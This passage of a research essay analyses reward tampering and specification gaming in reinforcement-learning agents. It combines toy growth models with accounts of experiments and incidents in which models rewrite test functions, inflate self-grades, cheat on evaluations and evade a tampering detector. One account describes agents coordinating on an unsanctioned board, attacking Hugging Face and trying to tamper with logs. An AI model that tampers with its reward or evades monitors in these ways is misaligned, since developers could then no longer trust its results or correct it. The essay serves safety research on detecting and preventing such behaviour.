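Once nearly every attempt is faithful, the average reward is close to 0.8, but the hack still earns 0.2 more, so in this model a long enough run always ends with the hack. By the softmax equation, a hack with probability 0.001 and Δ = 0.2 needs about 25,000 updates to reach a probability of one half, five times as many as on tasks that the agent can't do at all. Learning the honest skill first therefore slows tampering considerably, and the run may end before the hack takes over.

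The results so far assume that training follows the average update. When Geodesic simulated training with finite samples, runs from the same starting point had different outcomes, depending on which actions they sampled in the first few steps. Some starting points that reliably led to faithful work under the average update led to hacking in a fraction of the simulated runs, because those runs happened to sample the hack early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made the outcomes vary less. Even if a developer sees one run turn out well, another run from the same model could turn out differently.

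The same arithmetic applies to motives that earn equal reward. Geodesic gives its imaginary model a mixture of aligned and misaligned ways of thinking, which do equally well in training and differ only in unfamiliar situations. Both have the same advantage, so whichever starts out more common is reinforced more, and the ratio between the two keeps growing. The runs' reward curves look identical throughout. If a pretrained model occasionally does honest work because it expects a reward, that motive could become common or fade in this way before the model has tampered with anything. Geodesic says the toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

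### Keeping the button away

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner proposes withholding the reward button until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it, to prevent an early, accidental press. He compares this to keeping addictive drugs away from small children.

Whether this precaution is necessary depends on whether the robot first presses the button before or after it understands what the button does. Suppose a robot that starts as a random network needs 10,000 episodes before it can predict the button's effect on it. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bumping into the button in each episode, the chance that it never presses it in that time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. It will probably press the button around ten times. If pressing the button instead takes a sequence of actions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the robot will almost certainly understand the button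 before pressing it. The proposal is therefore aimed at simple kinds of tampering, which an untrained agent can do by accident.

While the button is out of reach, the probability of a press is zero whatever the robot is like, so the argument is as strong as it could be. The difficulties start when the developer hands the button over.

Someone has to know that the robot now understands the button. Parents can ask a teenager about addiction and get a meaningful answer, but it is less clear how to examine a network that has learned to pick up rubbish. Understanding is also not enough without the other values that Turner expects earlier training to supply, since many adults who know what a drug does to people take it anyway.

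The robot must then hold back very reliably. To keep the chance of even one press in a million later episodes below 10%, the probability of a press has to stay below about one in ten million per episode. Whether an occasional slip does any harm depends on the growth rule. If a press occurs once in a million episodes, pressing takes some five million updates to become common under the softmax equation, but only 138 under the replicator equation once pressing has started. The drift toward pressing also has to stay slower than whatever training does to support the robot's other values. Turner's proposal fits algorithms that follow the softmax equation much better than those that follow the replicator equation.

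Turner withdrew his argument from timing because pretraining teaches a language model about reward, which leaves no period of ignorance during which the button could be kept away. Pretraining also gives the model the skill to tamper. The robot had a tiny chance of carrying out a five-step edit and no idea what one was, whereas the language model can carry one out within a few hundred attempts and could explain the consequences beforehand.

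A model that knows what an edit would do to it could also decline to make one from the start, which is what Turner wanted from the robot. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration Hacking* that a model able to influence its own exploration can affect what training reinforces. But a model may know that reward changes its parameters without recognising, in the middle of a task, that a particular script supplies the reward. Its inclinations at that point come from pretraining and any fine-tuning that followed, not from a stage of reinforcement learning that the developer could have kept free of tampering. The
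 developer therefore needs to know how often the model tampers when reinforcement learning begins, and can estimate that rate by sampling, within the limits of finite testing.

Withholding the script could still help in another way, by giving the agent time to develop honest skill. In Geodesic's three-way model, this reduces the hack's lead from nearly 1 to 0.2. But the lead of 0.2 remains if the developer puts the script back within reach. The developer therefore has a reason to withhold it for the whole run, which would turn Turner's temporary precaution into ordinary isolation.

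### Whether tampering has to wait for a rare act

In the cases so far, the danger began with an unusual event. The critic of Turner's essay thought no unusual exploration was necessary, because small differences between the reward and the task turn up in ordinary episodes.

The softmax equation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the test script accepts only a wrong answer on 2% of the tasks, perhaps because its author confused two date formats. An agent that works out what the script accepts will pass those tasks, while an agent that follows the instructions will fail them, so thinking about the script has a lead of 0.02. If the agent already thinks about the script in 10% of its attempts, it will do so in half of them after about 3,300 updates. An edit that starts at 0.1% of attempts with a lead of 0.4 needs about 12,700 updates to reach half. In this example, thinking about the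 script spreads faster despite its smaller lead because the agent already does it much more often.

Still, this calculation depends on a small advantage in reward. If thinking about the script distracts the agent so that it fails 2% of the tasks it would otherwise solve, there is no advantage left to reinforce. The developer can also shrink the advantage by repairing the script.

Turner replied that he didn't see what an imperfect reward had to do with exploration, and that his claim was mostly about which experiences an agent has and how it can steer its own updates. The critic had also asked why GPT-3 (an early large language model) learned to represent the meanings of words if training only builds on what a network already does. Turner answered that predicting text is a different kind of training because each update pushes the network directly towards the right answer. In reinforcement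 learning, the agent has to produce the better attempt before an update can push towards it. This difference is real but doesn't help his case much here, because the agent that thinks about the script in a tenth of its attempts is already producing the better attempts.

The objection shows how training can lead to reward-seeking, which is not yet tampering. An agent that returns the wrong date because the script expects it is gaming the specification. Training can directly reinforce an edit only once the agent has made one. But an agent that habitually checks what the script will accept has already opened the script and found the relevant line. If it takes each of the five steps with a probability of 60% instead of 30%, its chance of an edit rises from 0.0024 to 0.078, or about one attempt in 13. The agent still has to sample an edit, but the mis-scored episodes can make it very likely to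 do so during training.

### Exploration by planning

The other objection is that multiplying five small probabilities makes sense only for an agent that takes each step by chance. An agent with a model of the world can imagine the whole sequence, see that it ends in reward, and carry it out on purpose. If it thinks of the plan once in 100 episodes and completes each step 95% of the time, its chance of an edit is 0.01 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.8%, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for the agent acting by chance.

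One commenter on Turner's essay expected advanced AI to come from agents of this kind, because random exploration is too slow when rewards are rare and plans are long. The commenter pointed out that people keep finding new ways to stimulate their own reward systems, even though societies work hard to steer them away from it. People tend to damage themselves in the process, which limits how far it goes, but a machine might not lose any ability. Turner restricts his essay to methods that don't plan with a world model, so this objection mostly concerns how widely his conclusion applies.

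Language models don't fall clearly on either side of that boundary. Policy-gradient methods train them without a separate world model, but a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts can plan in words. Its five steps are then far from independent. Suppose it considers editing the script in 5% of its attempts, decides to go ahead in half of those, and then completes each step 90% of the time. Its chance of making the edit is about 1.5%, six times that of a model that takes each step independently with a probability of 30%.

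Planning also gives an agent the foresight that Turner's argument needs, so better exploration doesn't simply make tampering more likely. But if the agent does tamper, planning changes what training reinforces. A clumsy robot that falls against a button has no intention for the update to strengthen. But if a language model reasons that a script determines its reward, edits the script and receives a 1, the update makes both the reasoning and the edit more likely. Such a model may already be pursuing tampering the first time it samples it.

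## What trained systems have done when tampering was possible

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic found that a version of Claude rewrote its reward function in fewer than 1% of held-out trials. Turner gives the count as 8 in 33,000, or about one in 4,000. The model nearly always left the reward function unchanged even though it was visibly broken, which Turner says is exactly what his 2022 essay predicted.

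Training had rewarded gaming on earlier tasks, and the count mostly measures how often that habit extended to the reward function in the held-out trials, which was seldom. The trials don't show what effect rewarding the eight edits during training would have had. More recent experiments have rewarded such edits.

### When rewriting the tests brings reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built something close to the coding agent with the writable test script. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. In one version of the training, but not in the control, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. Wu and Tang chose models from before reinforcement learning on checkable answers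 became routine, so that any tampering would come from their own training run.

From the first step, a large share of attempts rewrote the test function, so the models didn't need a rare lucky attempt to discover the idea. Most of these attempts failed because the model wrote new tests that its own code couldn't pass. After about ten steps, both models had mostly stopped rewriting the tests and were trying to solve the problems. They solved few of them, and from about step 25, after roughly 6,400 attempts at 256 per step, they went back to rewriting the tests. The new tests printed a message and checked nothing. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in both models with five different random seeds.

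Wu and Tang then gave the trained models new problems and left the test function writable. Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests in 99.9% of attempts and Llama in 78.9%. The control models, which now had write access for the first time, did so in 2.5% and 1.9%. Two larger models that had already undergone reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reached 79.0% and 75.2% when trained with write access, but the paper reports no control for these.

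The difference in reward explains most of this. The Phi-4-mini control solved about 15% of the test problems. A model whose code always compiles and solves 15% of its problems earns about 0.95 on average, while a successful rewrite earns 3.5. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to it. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting.

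This is strong evidence that training can make occasional tampering routine, at least in small models that can tamper easily. Wu and Tang don't claim that their setup is typical of commercial training, and they note that locking the test file would be simpler than any countermeasure they tried.

It is harder to tell whether the models were pursuing reward or had just acquired a habit. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini with write access to the tests, then took the access away. Without it, the model solved only 1.2% of the same kind of problem, although it still solved 57% of the problems in a different coding test. A reward optimiser that knew it couldn't alter the tests would have solved as many problems as it could. But the prompt contained only the problem and the first line of the function, so the model may have had no way to know that its access was gone. A reward optimiser that assumed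 it could still alter the tests would have failed in the same way.

Wu and Tang also looked for the motive in the networks' internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single idea, such as taking a shortcut, and used the average difference in activity between them as a direction for scoring each attempt. An attempt that rewrote the tests had a higher shortcut score than one that didn't about 97% of the time. Scores for deception and for awareness of being evaluated were much less closely associated with rewriting. Wu and Tang conclude that rewriting is more an opportunistic shortcut for the models than a strategy aimed at the evaluator. However, all three shortcut pairs they print as examples are about scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing the fault. A high shortcut score could therefore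 reflect reasoning about what earns reward as easily as an attempt to save effort.

None of the countermeasures eliminated the behaviour. One lowered the reward for attempts with a high shortcut score, which brought the rate down to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama. Another penalised attempts that a language model judged to be exploiting the evaluator, which left the rates at 31.6% and 23.6%, respectively.

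### Grades and preferences as the channel

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting separates the effect of reward from ordinary overconfidence by including a control in which the model still graded its own work but the grade did not affect the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 in the control and about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Using the grade as the reward therefore added roughly 0.37, but more than half of the inflation was present without it. On judging whether film reviews were positive, where right answers are clear, the excess was about 0.20 with the grade as reward and close to zero or below in the control.

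The training method helps explain why the summaries stayed so poor. Each update covered both the summary and the grade that followed it, so a bad summary and its high grade became more likely together. Control over the reward doesn't always make a model abandon its task, however. The second model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the answers right.

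Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a less direct form of tampering. In a common form of training, raters compare a model's answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction then serves as the reward. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". The rater, another language model, preferred the better answers, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as quality. Training the model on this reward raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. People who made the same comparisons also preferred the answers containing the word.

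Here the trained model changed the grader through its own output, without access to the grader's files. But the experimenters had planted the link between the word and quality, so the result doesn't show that a model would create such a link by itself. The word also became more common when they picked the best of several answers using outside reward models that had no preference for it, so the link with quality was enough to spread the word even without a distorted grader.

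### What the training score hides

A rewritten test function is easy to recognise, but gaming can be much harder to see from the training score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found this in a task where the true quality of a model's explanations was known exactly. Training on the exact score raised quality from 0.73 to 0.87. The experimenters then trained on flawed versions of the score, one of which checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were sufficient for the decision. A model trained on that version learned to cite eight features when three were enough, because citing eight makes almost any explanation sufficient. Three of the four kinds of flaw produced bad habits, none of which were visible in the flawed scores.

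*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that developers who train a model with an automatic checker can't tell which accepted answers were correct if the checker's verdicts are their only information about correctness. Even a complete record of the prompts, answers, verdicts and model parameters wouldn't settle this, because many different assignments of right and wrong fit the record equally well. Developers have outside information about edits to a script, since a rewritten test is never a solution to the problem. They can therefore count these edits much more reliably than gaming, but they may still miss tampering that works through a rater's beliefs.

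### Reinforcing honest answers for the wrong reasons

An August 2025 forum post, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, reports that training can reinforce hacking even when the developer catches every hack and rewards only honest work. GPT-4o-mini had to write short functions and could see the test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, it had to write a special case for the wrong one. When instructed to pass the tests even by special-casing, it special-cased 28% of the time. The experimenters kept only honest solutions, checked many by hand, and fine-tuned the model on these 146 solutions with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model then special-cased more often than before fine-tuning. When they left the instruction in during fine-tuning, it special-cased less often.

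The written reasoning that came with the honest solutions probably caused the effect. Half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. The model learned to think about the tests without being told to. Fine-tuning on the same solutions also made GPT-4o special-case more often. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, special-cased less often afterward, but still more often than when they were fine-tuned with the instruction left in.

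Turner had suggested that correct labels might still produce bad habits, and he sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the thinking behind an action. A commenter agreed that the training makes such reasoning more frequent, but raised Turner's own caveat from 2022 that an update can work through computations other than the ones that produced the action. Others wanted to see the model trained on the answers alone, and one expected this to remove most of the effect.

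The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and the post says its mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. It also tested gaming, not tampering. But the same concern applies to a coding agent when its whole attempt gets one advantage. If the agent considers editing the script, decides against it and solves the task, the update can strengthen both its tendency to consider the edit and its tendency to refuse. Whether edits then become more common depends on which tendency changes more, and in the post's experiments that varied with how often the model hacked to begin with.

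### Habits that outlast the training task

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied training at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), they found that a model that learned to exploit its coding environments could go on to misbehave in unrelated tests. It sometimes sabotaged work or pretended to share its developers' aims, though certain countermeasures reduced the effect. Learning to exploit a reward can therefore change much more than how a model treats test scripts. The finding doesn't show that the model wanted reward, because sabotage and pretence may have no connection with any reward available in those tests.

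Thaman's study tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, in which they could run commands and edit files. The tests involved no training, and the instructions didn't mention evaluation or monitoring. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a weakness in the setup in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). Both models started from the same pretraining, but V3 then learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning.

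Thaman treats this as evidence of an association, because the two models differ in their whole training after that point. Reinforcement learning alone can't be the explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also had some and exploited nothing in the standard tasks. The exact rates are hard to reconcile with the stated sample. Thaman describes ten instances per family of tasks with six steps each, or 60 observations, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the rates for V3 in individual families are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The gap between the models is still large enough that its direction is probably right.

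Most of these exploits were not tampering in the sense used here. Thaman sorts them into six categories, including tampering. The most common overall were skipping or faking required steps (31%) and finding answers in nearby files (24%). In one case, R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the required trained model, and submitted invented results with an empty file. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the checker worked as built. But tampering was the most common category for OpenAI's o3 and the second most common for R1-Zero, so these models did sometimes change the code that measured them.

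Models used exploits more often when tasks were harder, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. When Thaman made the tasks harder to complete honestly and left the available exploits unchanged, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, though these two increases are too small to be reliable on their own. Protecting the files and tightening the checks cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without measurably reducing honest success. The 0.8% rate applies only to those particular defences.

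### Agents at work on an evaluation's score

Larger and newer systems have behaved similarly in evaluations. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Its examples are attempts to learn about hidden tests and to extract an expected answer, which fit gaming better than tampering.

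METR doesn't give a percentage for how often the model cheated, but its results depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement, and adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for monitoring to catch it, but a later model that seems better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection.

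In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 took part in the attack, and the main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked.

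Of all these cases, this one looks most like pursuit. The agents kept at it for days, tried several approaches and went far outside their task to learn how they would be scored. But this was an evaluation, so the score wasn't a reward used to update them. They may have wanted the score itself, or they may have been trying to finish an assignment they understood as getting the scorer to accept their work. The transcripts can't fully settle this, and noze reports that 7% of those examined were spoofed. The figure of 700 in 1,200 is a poor estimate of how often a lone agent would join such an attack, because the agents were influencing one another.

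### Turner's test and the dispute over motives

In the table, a stand-in is a score that did not update the model during the behaviour described.

| Case | Tampering or gaming | Reward | How the behaviour arose | Rate or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Tampering | Stand-in, in held-out trials | Induced by training on gameable tasks | 8 in 33,000 |
| Wu and Tang | Tampering | Real | Unprompted, with write access supplied | 99.9% and 78.9%; controls 2.5% and 1.9% |
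| Africa and Ting | Closer to gaming | Real | Unprompted, with the grade as reward | Excess grade 0.92; control 0.55 |
| Hahm and colleagues | Tampering through preferences | Real | Induced by fine-tuning | Favoured word in 19% of answers, then 100% |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Gaming | Real | Unprompted, with a flawed score | Eight features cited where three sufficed |
| *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* | Gaming | Stand-in, after fine-tuning | Induced by an instruction, later removed | Higher than before fine-tuning |
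| Thaman | Mostly gaming | Stand-in, in an evaluation | Unprompted | 0.6% for V3; 13.9% for R1-Zero |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly gaming | Stand-in, in an evaluation | Unprompted | More than any other public model tested |
| OpenAI's agents | Gaming and attempted tampering | Stand-in, in an evaluation | Unprompted | About 700 of 1,200 joined the attack |

In December 2025, Turner said a published result would prove him wrong about reward optimisers if it met three conditions. When the system clearly has to choose between getting more reward and finishing the task, it must choose the reward over 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so. The system must also act on the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever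 assigns the reward.

Wu and Tang's models come closest to meeting the conditions. All four tampered in more than 70% of attempts without being told to, and rewriting the test function directly changes the reward signal. It is debatable whether training with deliberately writable tests is standard. The larger gap is in the first condition, because the models never faced the choice that Turner describes. Tampering was nearly certain to earn the full reward. A correct solution would have earned the same reward, but the models were unlikely to find one. All their training problems were also of one kind.

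The models may have tampered from habit, but this doesn't count against the result, because Turner's definition covers an agent that reliably chooses reward even if it has no internal concept of reward and doesn't plan to get it. To meet the first condition, Wu and Tang could give their trained models a problem they can solve, with no reward for solving it, and a separate way to raise the reward without solving anything. They would then have to repeat this with other kinds of task. The earlier OpenAI experiment with hints about reward came closer to offering this choice, but it didn't involve tampering.

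Turner thinks the record supports his 2022 position. His observation that nearly all reward hacking was gaming no longer holds, because Wu and Tang's models tampered in most of their attempts. He also inferred from the eight edits that trained systems don't care to tamper, but that conclusion was too broad because the experiment didn't reward the tampering it measured. His account of how training works does fit the new results well, since edits became common when they brought reward and stayed rare in the controls.

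Some critics reject the distinction that Turner's reading depends on. One argued in an online discussion that his claim covers a narrow and largely obsolete class of learning algorithm, and that language models such as Claude hack because reward is what they optimise. Defenders of this view have mostly offered theory when asked for a theorem or a paper. Another critic, who had studied how reward shapes human decisions, expects capable planning agents to pursue reward more consistently than people do, because people are bad at predicting and adding up future rewards. This critic accepted that this wasn't the experimental answer the questioner wanted.

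Gaming alone can't show which side is right, since a model can hard-code answers either out of habit or because it wants reward. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits with visible reasoning, but typical examples presented the exploit as an efficient way to complete the task, which could be a sincere misunderstanding or a convenient justification. The critics' view makes a distinct prediction only where pursuing reward and doing the apparent task would lead to different behavior, and the table contains no clean test of this.

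Even if the result were positive, the model might have been imitating stories about AIs that want reward, a possibility Turner raised. Repeating the experiment with a model whose training text contained nothing about AI would help test this, but none of the experiments above used such a model. An agent that rewrites its tests is a problem for its developer whether or not it is imitating those stories.

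Turner's 70% threshold works for a dispute about what trained agents reliably choose, but it is far too high for a safety standard. Phi-4-mini was well below it after Wu and Tang's most effective countermeasure, yet still rewrote its tests in about a quarter of its attempts.

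## When a worst-case argument is needed and when a probabilistic one is enough

A tampering rate of one in a million may be reassuring or almost meaningless, depending on whether the agent stumbles into tampering or looks for it. Buck Shlegeris drew this distinction in 2021 in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. Shlegeris expects the AI to find something they miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, the AI chooses which ones to propose, so blocking most of its ways past the check achieves little if one remains.

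Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, does not optimize against the developer. Some of the policies it could produce might wirehead, but they do harm only if a training run produces them. The risk therefore depends on how common such policies are among those that training is likely to reach. Shlegeris says that if half of these likely policies were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving.

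During training, gradient descent selects a policy, and the policy then selects actions. A developer can reasonably make a probabilistic argument about which policy will emerge, but may still need a worst-case argument about what a policy that tries to tamper with its reward would do.

### Other reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris lists several more reasons why people assume that things will go badly. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested asking whether each is a reason to expect things to go badly or only a reason to work on the cases where they do.

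Some of the reasons are predictions. Most policies that training can find may be bad even though nothing selects for badness, and anyone who doubts this should argue about what those policies are like. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans. And a project may face a hundred unlikely dangers at once. If each has a probability of 0.1% and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%. Shlegeris offers this last point mainly as a reason to deal with each danger, but the total is also a prediction.

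Other reasons concern which research to do. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. Researchers may also work on the scenarios where their effort is most likely to change the outcome. Shlegeris takes these to be scenarios where the odds of disaster are about even, which is worse than researchers expect if they think disaster is unlikely, but better if they think it is likely.

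A researcher can design a test script to withstand an agent that tries everything, without believing that training will produce such an agent. However, one commenter on the post expected most worst-case assumptions to make a problem impossible to solve, as allowing every kind of corruption does in the no-free-lunch theorem. A more workable approach is to assume the worst about one part of the problem, such as the agent's behaviour, and something milder about the rest.

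### From chance to pursuit

In the four-link chain from sampling to pursuit, the frequency of tampering is the right evidence as long as the agent tampers only by chance. Suppose the coding agent has ten ways to tamper and stumbles on each in one of every 10,000 attempts. If the developer closes nine of them, the total rate of tampering falls from about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and training has a tenth as many edits to reinforce.

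If nine of ten ways to tamper are closed, an agent that pursues tampering will look for the tenth. If it can try them freely, it will fail at most nine times before it succeeds. The earlier rate of tampering doesn't predict its success, because that rate measured how often behaviour not aimed at tampering happened to hit an opening.

Blocking most of the ways to tamper can still help if a failed attempt can get the agent stopped. Suppose nine of ten ways are blocked and the agent tries all ten in random order. If a monitor catches half of all failed attempts and the developer stops the agent the first time it is caught, the agent reaches the open way about 20% of the time. But an agent that can identify the open way by reading the code can avoid failed attempts altogether. Shlegeris's claim that partial blocking achieves little therefore applies best to agents that are capable or can search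 without being noticed.

*Adversarial attacks and optimal control* makes a similar point about repeated trials. In a random environment, the probability of complete failure over N tries falls in proportion to

$$e^{-NJ}$$

where J measures how surprising the failure would be. The formula doesn't apply if someone selects the trials. The post's example is Zillow, an American property company that bought houses. The sellers knew things about their houses that Zillow didn't, so they could systematically offer it bad deals. Suppose such a company values half of all houses 5% too high and half 5% too low. If it buys at random, the errors cancel out. If only the owners of overvalued houses accept its offers, it loses 5% on every house, however many it buys.

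Some probabilities are still useful when an agent is trying to tamper with its reward. A developer might be 99.9% confident that nothing the agent can write to affects its score. How hard the agent searches doesn't change whether an opening exists, so if the developer is right, searching won't help the agent unless it can create an opening, perhaps by persuading someone to give it access.

*Optimization Amplifies*, a 2018 post by the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with a number puzzle. The number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. A rough calculation makes it extremely unlikely that any number above 1 has this property in all the bases from 2 to 6, but nobody has proved that none does. A reviewer of the post pointed out that if no such number exists, even a superintelligence can't find one.

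It is harder to tell when an agent has gone from tampering by accident to seeking chances to tamper. A language model may already be reasoning about its reward the first time it edits a script, and an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity has a tampering rate of zero. A developer therefore can't use the observed rate to tell which kind of agent is in training. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is seeking chances to tamper, and knows of one that such an agent would find. The risk of tampering is then at least 1%, even if accidental edits occur once in a billion attempts.

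### Selection without intention

A policy can also become very good at tampering without looking for ways to tamper. Training with write access led Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini to rewrite its tests almost every time, while the control model seldom did. Wu and Tang think this was only an opportunistic shortcut. If so, the control's low rate was a poor guide to what such training would produce, even though no agent was trying to defeat the developer.

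Garrabrant argues that this is typical of optimisation, with or without an adversary. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000. The largest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96% of the time. In a second example, someone draws numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, that number is likely to be near 0 or 1, but with a great many, it is almost certainly near 1. Replacing 0.499 with 0.501 barely changes the result for ten draws, but with a great many, the number kept is near 0.

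The coding agent's reward has a similar threshold. In the two-action softmax model, a long enough run ends in tampering if edits bring 0.01 more reward than honest work, and in honest work if they bring 0.01 less. A short run looks much the same in both cases. To predict the long run, the developer has to know which action brings more reward, and testing a small sample of attempts may not be precise enough. Garrabrant wants researchers to understand such systems deeply and formally, much as engineers understand steam engines, but he considers certainty an impossibly high standard.

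*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* considers systems that use a second model as the grader. If the grader's verdict is the reward, training rewards exploiting the grader's mistakes, so even a simple procedure such as gradient descent can act as an adversary. The post describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Training with the right reward was enough to find the weakness, even if the opponent didn't understand what it was doing.

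An agent that has no intention of tampering with its reward can learn to do so only from tampering it happens to sample. Developers should therefore expect training to reinforce any reward-increasing tampering that the agent samples often. They can rely on a probabilistic argument only for tampering that the agent rarely samples, and even that can become more likely as the agent learns the intended task.

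The frequencies a monitor reports are better evidence if the monitor doesn't affect reward, because training then puts much less pressure on the agent to evade it. In the simulated apple world, an agent trained against the tampering detector learned to evade it. According to the post, some pressure returns if the developer uses the monitor to decide when to stop a run or change its settings, since this favours runs that the monitor happens to misjudge.

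In adversarial training, developers try to strengthen a model against attack by searching for inputs that make it fail and training it on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this for high-stakes settings, where a single failure could be catastrophic. According to the post *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, their language model remained exploitable afterwards, and methods that still work when some component fails are more promising.

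In an online debate over whether a safe AI must be able to withstand an adversary, the person who raised the question couldn't see where the adversary would come from. They argued that a system that tries to break its own safeguards is already unsafe, so the mistake must lie elsewhere in its design. Several people replied that the adversarial pressure comes from the agent's own planning, because an agent that searches for the plan its value estimate rates highest will tend to find plans that the estimate overrates. One compared this to players in a role-playing game who aren't the game master's enemies but still ruin the planned battles when they discover that bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion make an enormous explosion under the rules.

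The other side replied that planning serves the whole agent, and an agent that cares about the task has no reason to use its planning to fool itself. Some inputs could corrupt people's values too, and people manage partly by avoiding situations that would corrupt their judgement. Strong optimisation for a measure also doesn't necessarily make a system want that measure. Developers trained GPT-3 intensively to predict text, but if someone asks it to choose its own training text, it doesn't pick the easiest text to predict.

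Both sides are partly right about reward tampering because they are talking about different parts of the system. The test script determines what training reinforces, so training can reinforce behavior that exploits errors in the script, whatever the agent wants. The script therefore has to be robust to that selection. The agent's own idea of a working function may not have to be, if the agent really wants functions that work. Turner and his critics disagree about whether it does, but a robust script would protect the developer in either case.

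### When an error can be undone

So far, any tampering has counted as a failure, but a developer who can notice an edit and reverse its effects may be able to tolerate some edits. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. In such a situation, the developer only needs to care about the agent's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If conditions change and the agent behaves badly for a while, retraining corrects it before the harm adds up.

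Christiano makes this precise for an AI that takes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, assuming that the AI is aligned from then on, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of a decision. The goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

where the O allows for a constant factor. Take that factor to be 1. If a decision can cost at most 1 unit and the delay is 100 decisions, the loss over a million decisions is at most 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most 0.01 per decision. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be so large that the bound would mean nothing.

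Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar for networks, provided an aligned model is about as easy to find in training as a misaligned one. He also assumes that the developer has a good objective to train on and that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process. Reward tampering that persists violates the last assumption. If an edit permanently changes the test script, the new data are wrong too, and retraining on them makes the problem worse.

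Going back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's parameters, may solve this. Suppose the coding agent works on a sealed-off machine that the developer wipes after each task. A separate test, which the agent can't reach, shows that it is solving fewer tasks honestly while its reward rises. The developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint, locks the script and resumes training. The developer loses some computing time but didn't have to prove beforehand that the agent would never edit anything.

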